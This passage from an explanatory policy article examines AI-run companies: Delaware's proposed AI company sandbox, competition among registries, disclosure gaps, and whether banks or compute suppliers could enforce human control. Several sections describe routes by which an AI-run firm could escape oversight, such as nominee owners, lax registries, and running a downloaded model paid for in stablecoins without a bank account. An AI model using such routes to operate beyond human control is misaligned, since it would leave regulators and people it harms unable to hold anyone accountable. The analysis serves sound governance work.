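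Customers could demand information too. A manufacturer that buys translations for its safety manuals may want an invoice with a tax number, a contract with a firm it can sue and proof of insurance. An article on Technical.ly argues that because most businesses require their partners to carry liability insurance, an AI in charge of an LLC would have an incentive to learn and follow the law. This works for large contracts, but a person who pays $15 to have a letter translated is unlikely to ask for an insurance certificate.

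### Does competition lead to a race to the bottom?

LoPucki's warning that jurisdictions compete for registrations has gained some support since 2018. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. Other registries react to their rivals too. The Catawba zone adopted Wyoming's rules and added a second legal form, and the Marshall Islands cut its registration time from up to 60 days to at most 30.

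Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite this competition as a reason for the United States to act. They warn that if it doesn't offer autonomous companies a careful legal home, the activity will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A legislator in any other state could make the same argument about losing firms to Delaware. This reasoning gives every registry a reason to accept AI-run firms before others do, without setting a limit on how far that competition should go.

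Registries have so far competed mostly on speed, cost and choice, and this hasn't led them to stop requiring a human. Delaware's draft is considerably stricter than its ordinary LLC law, and the Bahamas added a human requirement in 2026. The Cayman foundation company, the easiest entity to run without an owner, dates from 2017 and wasn't written for AI. The risk of looser rules may be greater after Delaware's trial, when the legislature has to decide which conditions to keep. By then, companies that paid to take part will be asking for fewer conditions, and other states may be offering a version without them.

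### Does registration make AI-run firms accountable?

Supporters reply that AI agents are already doing business. An AI called Luna has managed stock, prices and hiring at a San Francisco shop since April 2026, Quinn reports, although no state offers an AIC. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the Delaware committee behind the draft, said Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to its share-trading platforms. If an AI agent acts through a registered company, anyone it harms can pursue a claim against that company, and an AIC would also have to hold some money.

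This argument works well for people who deal with an AIC, because they would see the disclosures before signing. It is weaker for everyone else. The bottling plant never dealt with the translation company, so nobody had to tell it that an AI had written the manual.

The public would see less than the supporters' language suggests. Callahan told the AI Commission that the sandbox would test agents "with regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology. An AIC's name, owner and purpose would be public, but the draft exempts the records that participants give the state, including their regular reports, from Delaware's freedom of information law. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company won't hand over its business plan if competitors can request it. But Delaware could publish accident reports without revealing how a product works.

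The sandbox is also voluntary. An ordinary Delaware LLC already protects its owner from the company's debts, costs less and doesn't have to explain its AI to anyone. An AIC adds clearer rules on the AI's authority to bind the company, and possibly an exemption from a licensing rule. Those benefits might persuade a careful business with a novel product but won't persuade a fraudster, so Delaware will tend to learn most about the firms that least need watching. The state could instead require every LLC managed by an AI to register as an AIC, but it would then have to identify them.

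### Do banks and computing matter more than registries?

Some people would place controls on the services a firm can't do without, rather than on registries. There are thousands of ways to form a company, but most trade in ordinary money passes through regulated banks, and large-scale computing comes from relatively few suppliers. If all these banks and suppliers required a responsible human, few ownerless companies could do much business, however many a permissive registry created. The Marshall Islands companies that need a second company for banking suggest that this already happens to some extent.

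Registration still matters under this approach because banks usually compare what a customer tells them with the official record. If the registry names a nominee as the person in control, a customer who gives the bank the same name will appear to be telling the truth. A registry that doesn't properly check who controls its companies therefore makes every later check harder and less reliable.

Control through banks also has drawbacks. Honest people already lose accounts because of where they come from or what business they are in, often without explanation. A bank told to watch for AI-run firms might refuse any small online company whose owner seemed hands-off. It would also often check the wrong thing, since a beneficial owner's name doesn't show whether that person can stop the AI, which Delaware's draft at least addresses.

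Relying on outside businesses and registries to check who is in charge works worst for a firm that earns stablecoins, pays for servers with them and runs a model it has downloaded. Such a firm might never open a bank account, and it needs a registry only to sign contracts or go to court. The server company may then be the only business that could ask who is in charge, and it has little reason to ask as long as the bill is paid.
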